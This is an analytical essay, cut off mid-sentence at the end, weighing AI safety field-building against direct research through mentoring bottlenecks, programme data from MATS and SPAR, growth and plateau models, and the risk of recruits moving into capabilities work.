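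For comparison, Holton and Yagudin used grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, to estimate that funding an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. They tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was slightly better than funding a typical project, but they did not assess the quality of the new researchers' work. They also noted that if money limits the field, adding researchers who need the same funder's support will not advance it.

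In the comments, Holton converted the camp's result into QARYs. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of work, the camp produces 333 QARYs per million dollars. Holton thought this was similar to CAIS's estimate for MLSS, but that estimate is 19. The comparison may have come from the figure for MLSS before adjustments for relevance and discounting, which is 270. Among the student programmes, the closest to 333 is undergraduate stipends, at 340.

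Another commenter, Joel Becker, objected that a career can't be worth ten discounted years at a 20% rate, since even an endless one would be worth only five, and noted that CAIS gives engineers a tenth of the weight it gives scientists. Holton then counted ten years of work as 4.5 discounted years, assumed that half of the recruits become scientists, ignored the rest, and arrived at about 75 QARYs per million dollars. He added that a three-year delay before recruits start work would halve this estimate.

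With that delay, the full range of costs gives 19 to 190 QARYs per million dollars, so the camp could match MLSS after all, but only at the top of the camp's cost range. These figures also assume that recruits' work is as relevant as adversarial robustness. If they worked on topics that CAIS rates as ten times as relevant, every figure would be ten times as high.

More recent data from 80,000 Hours allow a rough check. It credits nearly 100 careers to BlueDot Impact's team of seven but gives no cost. Assuming, for illustration, that seven people worked there for five years at a total cost of $150,000 each per year, the cost per career would be about $53,000. With a counterfactual share of 1% instead of 10%, it would be about $530,000.

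Low costs like the camp's are unlikely to hold for much larger budgets. At $30,000 per researcher, the $150 million or more that Bergal's team gave away in 2025 would have created at least 5,000 researchers, several times as many people as the whole field had then. Some of the money pays for other things, but a newcomer from a cheap programme often needs more expensive training before doing useful research. Replying to Holton and Yagudin, Ryan Kidd of MATS similarly thought that training and mentorship, not money, are generally the main limits on the number of new researchers.

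## Why mentoring depends on research

If training and mentorship limit the number of new researchers, as Kidd thinks, more recruiting may not increase that number. A field needs both newcomers who can do the work and experienced researchers with time to supervise them, and whichever group is scarcer limits how many people it can train each year.

### Applicants and mentors

Suppose a field attracts 400 able applicants a year and has 60 mentors who can each take three of them. It can train 180 people, so 220 miss out. Another 100 applicants would leave 320 without a place and add no researchers, whereas one more mentor would add three. If one of the 60 mentors stopped supervising to recruit full time, the field would train 177 people, however many applicants she found.

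Recruiting can still improve the quality of the people who get places. A strong new applicant displaces the weakest of the 180, so the field gains the difference between what the two would contribute instead of a whole extra career. That difference may be large, since 80,000 Hours thinks top performers are considerably more productive than their peers.

With 134 mentors, the field would have more places than applicants, and recruiting would matter again. Suppose one trainee in ten becomes a mentor three years later, no mentors leave, and the number of applicants stays at 400. The field would have 60 mentors for the first three years, 78 in the fourth and 137 in the seventh, enough to take every applicant. If the trainees who became mentors had all become recruiters instead, the field would still have 180 places. But if the deadline is only three years away, the first new mentors will arrive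 too late, and only people who can already supervise can add places.

MATS turns away most of its applicants. For summer 2026, it had about 100 mentors and made about 120 offers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications, two and a half times as many as three programmes earlier. Some of those applicants may not have been ready for research, but almost nine people for each offer reached the final stage, where applicants choose particular mentors (1,059 in total, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*).

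The field-building organisation Kairos runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme in which newcomers work on a mentor's project for three months. SPAR's *Advice for applying* says that mentors often have more strong applicants than places. But in autumn 2025, applications ranged from 249 for the most popular project to five for the least popular. Mentors often want specific skills, such as economics or experience of fine-tuning models, so one project may lack suitable applicants while hundreds compete for another.

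Low acceptance rates therefore do not prove that mentors are the scarcer input. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many take fewer people than they have room for. If mentors leave places empty because too few applicants meet their standards, adding mentors will not help much. In the example, this would happen if only 150 of the 400 applicants were able enough. The field would then need better-prepared applicants, or recruiters who look for particular skills.

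The number of mentors can also grow faster than the example assumes. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50% more than in its previous round, without changing its standard for mentors. Evidently, many researchers could supervise a newcomer but had not done so through SPAR. An organiser who finds such people and handles their applications can add places without supervising anyone.

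MATS stretches its mentors' time by employing research managers. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet a research manager every week for help with planning and obstacles.

The shortage of supervision continues after a fellowship ends. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete fellowships in 2026, perhaps twice as many as worked in the field in 2025. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* argues that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organisations without spare mentors therefore hire only people who need little supervision, which leaves many former fellows with nowhere to keep learning.

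### What mentors do for their students

The alignment field is too young for any study to have measured what mentors do for their students over a whole career, but older sciences have much longer records.

In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 to see whether people who train many students produce students who do the same. For comparison, they generated random family trees by swapping supervisors among students who had graduated in the same year, which kept each mathematician's graduation date and number of students unchanged. A stricter version also preserved the age gap between supervisor and student. If supervisors made no difference, the real tree should have looked like the random ones.

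Students of mathematicians who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more people than expected. Among students of mathematicians who trained ten or more, those from the first third of the mathematician's career trained 29% more people than expected, while those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

Malmgren and colleagues suggest that prolific supervisors may put less into each student as their careers go on. Another possible explanation is that students who hope to train many others prefer early-career supervisors, and the data cannot separate the two. Still, the results give no reason to think that only senior people make good mentors.

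How much attention each student gets may also affect who stays. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) linked training records to publications for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. The study defined a student's group size as the number of people the same mentor trained within five years of the student's graduation, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest. It counted students as surviving in academia if they trained at least one person within 25 years. This measure suits the multiplier argument because a chain of mentoring continues only through people who train others.

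Among students who graduated in the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower in big groups than in small ones. Survivors from big groups usually trained more people and received more citations than survivors from small ones. The difference in survival remained when the researchers matched students with similar records and controlled for differences between mentors. Students of mentors who published more were also less likely to survive.

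In big groups, the students who stayed had written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out. In small groups, there was no noticeable difference. Xing and colleagues take this as evidence that busy mentors have too little time for each student. However, mentors may also choose to write papers with the students who already seem most likely to succeed.

The best group size depends on whether mentors or students are scarce. Suppose 40% of students in groups of three become mentors, compared with 26% in groups of eight. A mentor with three students produces 1.2 new mentors, and one with eight produces about 2.1. The larger group is better if mentors are scarce, but if students are scarce, it is better to split the eight among several small groups, which would produce 3.2 new mentors.

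Sharing students between mentors may also help. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. PhD students with several supervisors later supervised more students than those with one. When the supervisors came from different intellectual backgrounds, students were more likely to train many people, but also more likely to train nobody. Some MATS projects, including many led by Anthropic researchers, already have several mentors.

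Some evidence also suggests that a mentor's own research matters. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* describes a study in which students of scientists who later won prizes were two to four times as likely as others to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become scientific stars. Since the mentors had not yet won, students could not have picked them for their prizes. But talented students may have recognised good researchers early, so the study does not show how much the mentors taught them.

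### Research that builds the field

Research trains mentors, because people usually need to complete projects before they can judge which of a student's ideas are worth pursuing. It also gives newcomers ongoing work to join. Neel Nanda had expected to go into finance, and his three AI safety internships had mixed results. He then took a job at Anthropic, where Chris Olah mentored him and he found that interpretability research suited him. After that, he told Bergal, he was almost certain to stay in the field.

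Marius Hobbhahn used his time at MATS to run experiments and develop a research agenda. He had concluded that deceptive alignment, where an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals, was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. To build them, he founded Apollo Research with people he had met at MATS, who would have had much less to join without his research agenda.

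Cotton-Barratt's point that direct work can build a movement applied especially to existential risk. In 2015 he thought a shortage of credible direct work was holding back interest in the subject, whereas people working on global poverty could already point to well-tested projects. He therefore suggested that existential risk researchers choose projects that clearly demonstrate a way to help, even if other projects would have a larger direct effect in the short term. He also warned that a movement with too little direct work is easy to criticise and hard to explain.

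He did not think this made research the best form of movement-building in general. In his model, research improves people's opinion of a movement once they hear about it, but does not make more people aware of it. The case is probably weaker for AI safety now than it was in 2015, because safety papers appear regularly at leading conferences and several governments have AI safety institutes. It still applies to new areas of alignment where nobody has yet shown that progress is possible.

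Readers of the Global Priorities Project version of Ord's essay disagreed about how much research leads to more research. One thought that interesting research attracts researchers and teaches a field things that abstract planning cannot. Another pointed out that early research speeds up a field's growth more if the amount of later work depends on what people have already done than if it depends mainly on time or on progress in AI. This reader doubted that AI safety research was growing in response to earlier work. Both could be partly right, because news about AI can bring in applicants while past research determines how many of them the field can supervise.

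### Who should move into field-building

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal proposes that marginal hires should help start field-building organisations. She includes hires at Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND, GovAI, Epoch, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. Those who did not want to found an organisation could join one early enough to help set its strategy.

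If marginal hires moved out of research, the field would lose little supervision at first, because most of them probably do not have trainees yet. It would lose more later, because some of them would have become mentors after a few more years of research.

Greenblatt's preference for having working researchers give more of their own time reflects his view that research and field-building are complementary.

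A hypothetical example suggests that each proposal makes the other more useful. Suppose ten people leave research to start a programme, and 100 researchers each give a tenth of their time to supervising one trainee. Each group takes ten research-years a year away from research. Many of the researchers may never start supervising unless somebody finds and assesses applicants for them. The ten organisers can do that, but they have nothing to offer applicants unless researchers agree to supervise. Together, the two groups provide 100 places for 20 research-years, or a fifth of a research-year per place.

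Shlegeris was unsure how many marginal hires could do what Bergal proposes, but he considered MATS "at the very least competitive" with Redwood as a way to increase technical safety research. He added that following a rule against working on MATS in its early days would have been a bad mistake. He also encourages Redwood's staff to do field-building and plans to do a lot of it himself.

The history of MATS supports parts of all three positions. Full-time Stanford students started it as a side project, so its founders did not need long research careers. But it needed experienced researchers as mentors, some of whom work at Redwood. MATS also lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alignment Research Center among the groups that take its fellows. If fewer people had stayed in research, MATS would have had fewer mentors. Its success is also weak evidence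 of how often such projects fail, since a student programme that closed after one round would be much less well known.

### The first five years of a career

Someone new to alignment can start by teaching introductory material. The organiser of a reading group needs to understand the basic arguments and choose good material, but does not have to supervise original research. 80,000 Hours suggests leading discussions for an existing course, starting a student group or organising a talk or an informal dinner. It also warns that university groups easily fall apart without strong organisers.

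Running events is another option early in a career. Bergal has found that programmes and events can affect careers without being exceptionally good, whereas most of the influence of books, blogs and videos comes from a few successful ones. Running programmes and events mainly takes initiative, social skills and practical organisation. Rachel Weinberg studied AI safety for a semester, decided she did not want to do research, and later founded The Curve, a conference that brings together people with different views on AI.

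Supervising research requires more experience. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so someone could begin mentoring a small project within the first five years of their career. Leading a larger research agenda at MATS usually takes a stronger record, because applicants choose mentors partly for the problems they work on.

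Part-time mentoring takes up a fairly small share of a researcher's year. SPAR mentors commit two to ten hours a week for three months, or about 26 to 130 hours, which is 1.3% to 6.5% of a 2,000-hour working year. Each newcomer usually works five to 20 hours a week on the mentor's own project. If a mentor spends five hours a week supervising two people who each work ten, her project loses nothing as long as an hour of their work is worth at least 15 minutes of hers.

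Moving into field-building full-time has a larger downside. 80,000 Hours thinks that people generally find it easier to go from direct work to field-building than the other way round. Research leaves a visible record and builds expertise in one subject, and field-builders often get less guidance from experienced colleagues. But field-building offers quick feedback, a wide network and, in a growing organisation, rapid promotion. Early field-building also does not rule out research later, especially for someone who does both as a student. Gabriel Wu directed Harvard's AI safety student group and completed an interpretability bootcamp before he joined OpenAI's alignment team.

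The career argument for doing research first conflicts with the switching rules, under which a field should grow first and do research later. Those rules assume that people are equally good at field-building whenever they start. Suppose someone has six years before the deadline and will spend either the first two or the next two on field-building and the rest on research. Recruits from the first two years would have five years left on average, while recruits from the third and fourth years would have three. If returns are linear and recruits start work at once, field-building first is better unless two years of research would make this person at least two-thirds more effective at field-building.

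That much improvement is plausible for someone who wants to supervise research but can't yet, and less likely for someone who organises retreats. So a person who is already good at running events has little reason to wait, while a future mentor should usually do some research first.

Personal fit can matter more than the average multiplier. Suppose an average person's field-building multiplier is 3. Someone who is twice as productive as average in research, but only a third as effective at field-building, has a multiplier of 0.5 and should do research. Someone who is half as productive as average in research, but average at field-building, has a multiplier of 6. One reader of Ord's essay similarly advised excellent AI researchers to do research and excellent advocates to build the movement.

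Cotton-Barratt uses this idea to explain how an average applies to an individual's choice. The people who are best at either research or movement-building should generally do the work they are best at. The overall value of movement-building determines what those in between should do. A higher average multiplier would move more of them into field-building, but need not change the choice of someone with an unusual strength.

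Most people can't know whether field-building or research suits them before trying both. 80,000 Hours recommends testing field-building through a part-time project. Someone could run a reading group one term and work on a small research project the next, then ask the participants and a mentor what was useful. If people stop attending the reading group, that is evidence too. Since autumn 2026, MATS has also had a track for founders and field-builders, where people can try that work with a mentor.

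Fear of being unable to return to research may put some people off. A commenter on Bergal's post proposed that funders guarantee chosen founders a monthly stipend for up to five years if their projects fail and they cannot find another decent job. The commenter expected funders to pay out little, because most people good enough to get such an offer would soon find work.

Ryan Kidd tried both kinds of work before choosing. He helped run an effective altruism group during his physics PhD and then joined the MATS pilot, where John Wentworth mentored his research. While still a participant, he sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and they invited him to join the team. He has co-led MATS since late 2022.

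## Does the multiplier shrink as the field grows?

Bergal's comparison of field-building with direct research has shifted as the field has grown. In 2021 she split her time at Coefficient Giving between grants for technical safety research and grants for capacity-building. She later moved to capacity-building full time, partly because she thought that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* she still calls capacity-building massively underrated, but thinks technical research opportunities look significantly better than in 2021.

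She is comparing grants, not careers, but the field-building multiplier can shrink in the same way. It falls if a year of recruiting leads to less research than before, or if the recruiter's own research has become more valuable.

### The size of the field

80,000 Hours bases its 2025 estimate on Stephen McAleese's count of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical safety and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The two totals imply growth of about 40% a year, although a more complete list of organisations may explain part of the increase.

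McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many people worked on safety at each. His technical list has 620 people at active organisations, and his non-technical list has 489. The technical list includes 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that also runs training programmes, so some of the 620 are field-builders. It also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

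One academic reader thought the count was much too low, because many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Another reader, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The centre has 25 people on the list.

For technical staff, McAleese found that an exponential curve fitted best, with growth of 21% a year since 2010. For non-technical staff, a straight line fitted well, despite faster growth from about 2023. If technical staff keep growing exponentially at 21% a year, 620 people will become about 4,200 in ten years, whereas linear growth of 130 people a year (21% of 620) would bring the total to about 1,900. One reader thought the technical curve was already levelling off into an S-curve. McAleese replied that it flattened in 2025 only because he had made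 the count in September.

There are 2026 figures for papers but not for people. One count used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, by its title and abstract. The model classified 9 papers as AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, not including that year's NeurIPS. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

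Much of this growth came from outside the organisations that field-builders usually recruit for. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one. The search missed some links, and the count uses a broad definition of safety that includes a lot of work on adversarial robustness. Even so, many researchers now seem to take up safety topics without help from a safety programme. If the same is true of the people these programmes recruit, less of a typical recruit's safety career is due to the programme than in 2019.

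### Steady growth with a falling multiplier

A field can grow at the same rate for years while each field-builder achieves less and less. For example, a field of 500 people, 25 of them full-time field-builders, might gain 125 people in a year. Later, with 1,000 people and 100 field-builders, it might gain 250. The growth rate is 25% both times, but if the builders caused all of the growth, each one added five people in the earlier year and only 2.5 in the later one.

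Ryan Kidd reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold each year and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of new researchers per fellowship application falls by about 30% a year. Repeat applications may explain part of the fall.

Kidd concludes from the same figures that the field needs more training programmes and more founders. This is compatible with a falling return to recruiting, because a surplus of applicants over places lowers the value of recruiting another applicant while raising the value of another good programme.

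### The effect of a plateau

How much a recruit adds also depends on how close the field is to the size at which it will stop growing. The following derivation is an illustration, not a published result. It uses logistic growth, in which a field of N people at first grows at a rate g and slows down as it approaches its plateau K:

Growth per year = gN(1 − N/K)

Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, a recruit's value is the growth still to come multiplied by the time by which the recruit advances it. The growth still to come is K − N. One extra person advances the curve by one divided by the growth per year. So the recruit's value in research-years is

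(K − N) / [gN(1 − N/K)] = K/(gN)

At g = 0.25, a recruit is worth 40 research-years when the field is a tenth of its final size, 8 when it is half, and 4.4 when it is nine tenths. The value never falls below 1/g, or four research-years here. When the field is near its final size, a recruit fills a place that someone else would have filled about four years later on average.

This result doesn't account for deadlines or discounting. The next table adds a deadline by using the field's size at the deadline instead of its final size.

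| Current size as a share of the plateau | No deadline | 10 years left | 5 years left | 3 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plateau | No limit | 44.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| One tenth | 40 | 21.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Half | 8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Nine tenths | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

With three years left before transformative AI, a recruit to a young field is worth less than twice as much as a recruit to a nearly full one. With no deadline, the recruit to the young field is worth nine times as much. K therefore matters most to people who expect a lot of time before transformative AI.

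Nobody knows K, the size at which the field will plateau, and headcounts won't reveal it soon. Suppose McAleese's technical list, which has 620 people, is currently growing by 21% a year. A recruit is then worth about 47 research-years if the plateau is ten times the current size, but only about five if it is twice the current size. In three years the field would have about 1,075 people in the first case and about 940 in the second, which is 13% lower. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, 22% below his later count. An error that large would hide the difference between a field at a tenth of its plateau and one already at half.

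K may also differ between topics. The count of conference papers includes 657 on interpretability from 2019 to 2026, but only nine on AI control, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Recruiting someone into control may be more like recruiting someone into the whole field ten years ago. However, conference proceedings leave out blog posts, reports and workshop papers, where a lot of safety research appears, so control is probably larger than nine papers suggest.

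### Easier recruits and the costs of size

A growing field tends to recruit the most interested people first. One commenter on Kidd's post said this happened at MATS, where the early programmes drew on people who had followed AI safety for years and wanted a summer of research. Most of them had soon taken part, so later, larger programmes had to admit a higher proportion of newcomers. A newcomer may be less likely than someone with years of interest to have joined the field anyway, but usually needs more training.

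In a 2017 foreword to his article on movement growth, Cotton-Barratt added another reason for decline. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and further work on the same problem brings diminishing returns. Doubling a movement's size may therefore produce much less than double the value. He had overlooked this in 2015 because his main example was global poverty, where more supporters help even when a movement is already large.

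An invented example shows how these demands on people's time affect the multiplier. Suppose that for every 1,000 people in a field, each member loses 5% of their working time to meetings, reviewing and keeping up with other people's work. A field of 1,000 then does the work of 950 people who lose no time, and a field of 5,000 does the work of 3,750. One more recruit to the field of 5,000 adds only half a person's work, partly because everyone else loses a little more time. Beyond 10,000 people, each recruit reduces the total.

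Diminishing returns by themselves don't necessarily change the multiplier, because they can reduce the value of the recruiter's research as much as the recruit's. Coordination overhead does lower it, because each recruit takes time from everybody else, whereas a researcher who stays in research adds no new burden.

Cotton-Barratt also noted that some people have far more to contribute to a problem than others. The ideal community might include as many people as possible who are very well placed to help, and few others, so for some problems it could be quite small. If he is right, the multiplier for an average recruit may fall to zero while the multiplier for an exceptional one stays high.

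A shortage of posts has a similar effect. Kairos and Constellation estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. If a field of 1,100 grows by 25%, it gains 275 posts, or about one for every seven of those fellows. The true odds are better, because some fellows are still students, some complete more than one fellowship, and some find work at universities or companies that McAleese did not count. But when qualified fellows outnumber posts, training another one mostly changes who gets hired.

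### Academic engineering as a mature field

Universities have had this problem for decades. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) applies the reproduction number, R, to academic careers by counting the PhD graduates an average professor trains. It estimates that R was 7.8 for engineering in the United States in 2011.

Roy and colleagues, whose later estimate of R averaged 8.1, found that it rose from 5.4 in 2006 to about 9 in 2014, then stayed roughly level until 2021. Between 2006 and 2014, a graduate's chance of a tenure-track post fell from 18.5% to 10.9%. Each professor was training more people, but a smaller share of those people could go on to train others in the same way.

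The figure varies widely between subjects. Roy and colleagues put it at 17.3 for environmental engineering and 2.5 for architectural engineering, although universities classify some of these departments inconsistently. A US Bureau of Labor Statistics chart gives 6.9 for engineering and 3.4 for computer and information sciences.

Discover magazine objected that Larson and colleagues' approach treats every PhD graduate as a would-be professor. Many graduates want to work elsewhere, so the R at which training matches demand must be above 1. Roy and colleagues cite a survey of 3,253 graduate students in which fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. If half of engineering graduates wanted one, training would match demand at an R of 2, still far below 8.

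A professor who trains one more engineer adds a skilled worker to the economy but probably doesn't increase the number of professors. The comparison with alignment is imperfect, because a university's budget limits its professorships more tightly than anything limits alignment research. Companies, governments and charities can hire alignment researchers, and a large new donor could fund many posts at once.

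### New money and new shortages

A commenter on Bergal's post expected much more funding for AI safety very soon, from people made wealthy by Anthropic and from wider public concern about AI. The commenter argued that once money is plentiful, the bottleneck becomes good people and projects to fund, which capacity-building produces. Since programmes take time to set up, the commenter thought field-builders should start as early as possible. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that a stock-market listing by Anthropic will bring a surge of donations.

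At Holton and Yagudin's estimate of $80,000 a year per researcher, an extra $100 million a year would support 1,250 researchers, more than McAleese counted in the whole field. In the plateau model, money that doubles K also doubles the value of a recruit, from 8 research-years to 16 for a field that was halfway to its old plateau.

More money will help less if researchers are no longer the people in shortest supply. Kairos and Constellation expect programmes to train only about 300 non-research fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 research fellows. 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, a policy organisation, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month fellowship, but only a few qualified people responded when it was hiring someone to help run the fellowship at the same time.

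In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz (2026) argues that the field lacks programme managers, operations staff and organisational leaders because no clear career path leads to those jobs. Ambitious young people apply for technical fellowships instead, even when research does not suit them. Most participants in Kairos's fellowship for organisers of university groups have gone on to research roles. Topaz's post launched Kairos and Constellation's training programme for generalists, so its argument also promotes that programme.

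The shortage of experienced people is probably harder to fix. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviewed the published evidence up to April 2026, concludes that the field probably needs more leaders because senior people are scarce. It also warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable.

These shortages can give field-building a high multiplier even in a field with too many junior researchers. Suppose 100 qualified fellows cannot find posts, and a founder starts an organisation that employs ten of them. The field gains ten research-years a year without recruiting anyone new, provided the organisation's funding would not otherwise have paid for equally good work. A manager who allows an existing team to take on three more people adds three research-years a year. Training more fellows than there are posts adds little.

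Kidd, who runs MATS and acknowledges the conflict of interest, wants the field to give founders more status. He thinks people who are cautious about AI are seldom enthusiastic about starting companies, so the field attracts too few natural founders. Neel Nanda replied that founding a good AI safety organisation is very hard and that people should usually gain experience in the field first. He struggled to think of organisations that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd answered that Nanda had written relatively few papers and had little experience as a mentor when MATS first approached him.

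If Nanda is right, recruiting beginners won't relieve the shortage of founders for several years. The people best able to relieve it are already in the field, where their own research may also be most valuable.

### Lower standards

The calculations so far assume that an additional researcher does useful work. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement for AI safety because rapid growth would lower the field's quality. Kidd says he does not really understand the concern, because programmes and funders can reject weaker candidates and online forums can hide poor posts. He expects growth to be worthwhile even if it lowers the average quality of researchers.

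A field's total output can rise even as its average productivity falls. If 250 people who are half as productive join a field of 1,000, average productivity falls by 10%, but the field still does 12.5% more work. That gain disappears if the newcomers also take up about 11% of everyone's time, for example because good papers become harder to find and funders have to read more weak applications.

A critic replied to Kidd that strict selection would itself cause this kind of damage. In the critic's view, rejected applicants who feel entitled to a place learn to imitate strong candidates, so applications and references become less informative. In the worst case, groups try to weaken the field's judgement so that they can get in. The critic compared this with the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards and inflate grades.

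They also disagreed about whether it had already happened at MATS. The critic claimed that the median participant had been getting worse for several programmes and that about half couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd rejected the second claim. He pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, coding-test scores and job placements had all improved. The critic answered that one would expect a falling acceptance rate if more people were trying to game the selection.

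Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth MATS programmes guessed that the quality of participants had fallen slightly. They thought the fourth had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. Most participants in the eighth were very concerned about existential risk, although a few seemed never to have thought much about it.

Part of the dispute is about what MATS should select for. Kidd said that most of its mentors care mainly about research ability, usually in machine learning, and he approves of this. The critic wants people who understand why the problem matters and can judge which research would help. The programme may be producing better researchers each year by Kidd's measures and still, by the critic's, be producing fewer people who will work on the right problems.

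Another commenter, Jeremy, thought this made multipliers easy to overestimate. He said that recruits often drift from the real problem to an easier one whose solution does not help, and he believed that MATS had come to favour mentors who work on such problems. He later called his comment low-effort, praised MATS as the best-run organisation he had encountered, and said that most of the alignment field makes the same mistake. But if he is right about the field, much of the direct research that recruiters give up is equally misdirected, so the mistake may reduce the value of alignment work as a whole more than it reduces the multiplier.

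### Recruits who advance AI capabilities

A recruit can also do harm, for example by taking a job that makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer. One commenter on Kidd's post had helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, between 2018 and 2020. The participant whose mind the commenter had most obviously changed started with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it, but a few months later quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

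Few MATS alumni seem to follow this path, though estimates range from about 1% to 10%. MATS's 2024 survey found that one of 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on capabilities. Kidd later estimated that about 2% of alumni work on capabilities at frontier AI companies. In a reply under Bergal's post, MATS reported eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio implies about 10% work in capabilities. This figure may be higher than Kidd's because it includes jobs outside the frontier companies.

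Whether 10% is a lot depends on how much harm each capabilities researcher does. If 80 alumni in 100 do useful safety work and ten work on capabilities, the programme breaks even when one capabilities researcher does as much harm as eight safety researchers do good. MATS suggested in its reply that the harm is far smaller, and that it might take 100 new capabilities researchers, or possibly ten, to cancel out one new safety researcher.

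A commenter explained the reasoning with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people to each side. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1 because 500 people are a much larger addition to the smaller group.

However, that argument leaves out the effect on timing. As a rough illustration, suppose progress in AI is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, and the deadline is ten years away. Adding one capabilities researcher to 10,000 brings the deadline forward by a thousandth of a year. If 1,100 safety researchers are at work when it arrives, they lose 1.1 research-years, while one additional safety researcher would contribute ten. About nine capabilities researchers would therefore cancel out one safety researcher. But if the safety field has grown to 10,000 people by then, one is enough, because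 a larger field loses more work when the deadline moves forward.

Job titles are also a poor guide to the effects of the work. Improving the reliability of AI systems can make them safer and more profitable to develop. Some people on Bergal's thread worried that methods that work on current systems will encourage companies to build stronger systems on which those methods fail. The critic of Kidd's post expected many new "AI safety" companies to sell training environments that mainly improve capabilities. Kidd knew of two roughly similar companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

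### Counting the harms and the benefits

Bergal accepts that capacity-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to large audiences, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She includes among the substantial harms the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and once a major donor to effective altruism. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger than the harms, and she expects most projects run by thoughtful, well-informed people to do good.

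80,000 Hours mentions critics who think the field has sped up AI by drawing attention to its economic potential, or made political agreement harder by associating safety with liberal politics. It believes that field-building has bad outcomes much less often than good ones, partly because a mediocre introduction more often makes people curious than puts them off. But it admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey, so such harm would be easy to miss.

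A commenter on Bergal's post raised a much larger possible harm. Loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. The commenter argued that if those efforts are to blame for the companies, capacity-building has probably been strongly harmful overall.

Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies as a harm should also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk as a benefit. She thinks that without either, AI would have arrived somewhat later, but people would have understood its dangers less and had less time to prepare usefully. She also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than the early ones may have, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons. Growth elsewhere in AI makes field-building safer in this respect than it used to be.

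She credited part of this argument to Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, but he viewed capacity-building less favourably than she did. He found it plausible, though not obvious, that it had been strongly harmful overall. He thought some kinds were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test was whether a programme sends people to places where they will have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

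Another commenter on the thread thought that most current alignment work is useless, like most work in any field, and that more technical research was unlikely to make a big difference. The commenter believed recruits do most of their good by helping people understand the risks and by building tools that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. When somebody objected that newcomers who can't contribute to research get fewer chances to advance their careers, the commenter asked whether this meant jobs at AI labs, and added that few new hires there would be "a plus not a minus".

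On this view, research-years are the wrong unit for measuring a programme's value. A programme that trains 50 researchers for AI companies would have a high multiplier in research-years but little or no value. Helping a few officials negotiate an agreement might be very valuable, even if it produced no research.

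## What automated research does to the value of new researchers

The calculations so far include only research by people, but AI systems now do some alignment research too. A recruit's value therefore depends on whether AI labour replaces human researchers or makes them more productive.

### Substitutes and complements

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Let H be the number of human researchers and A the number of people it would take to do the AI's work. If AI can replace people in every task, the field's output is H + A research-years per year. One more person always adds one research-year per year, but this is a smaller share of the total as A grows. In a field of 1,000 people, that share is 0.1% with no AI labour and about 0.001% with AI labour equal to 100,000 people.

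If human and AI labour are complements, each makes the other more productive. Economists often represent this as

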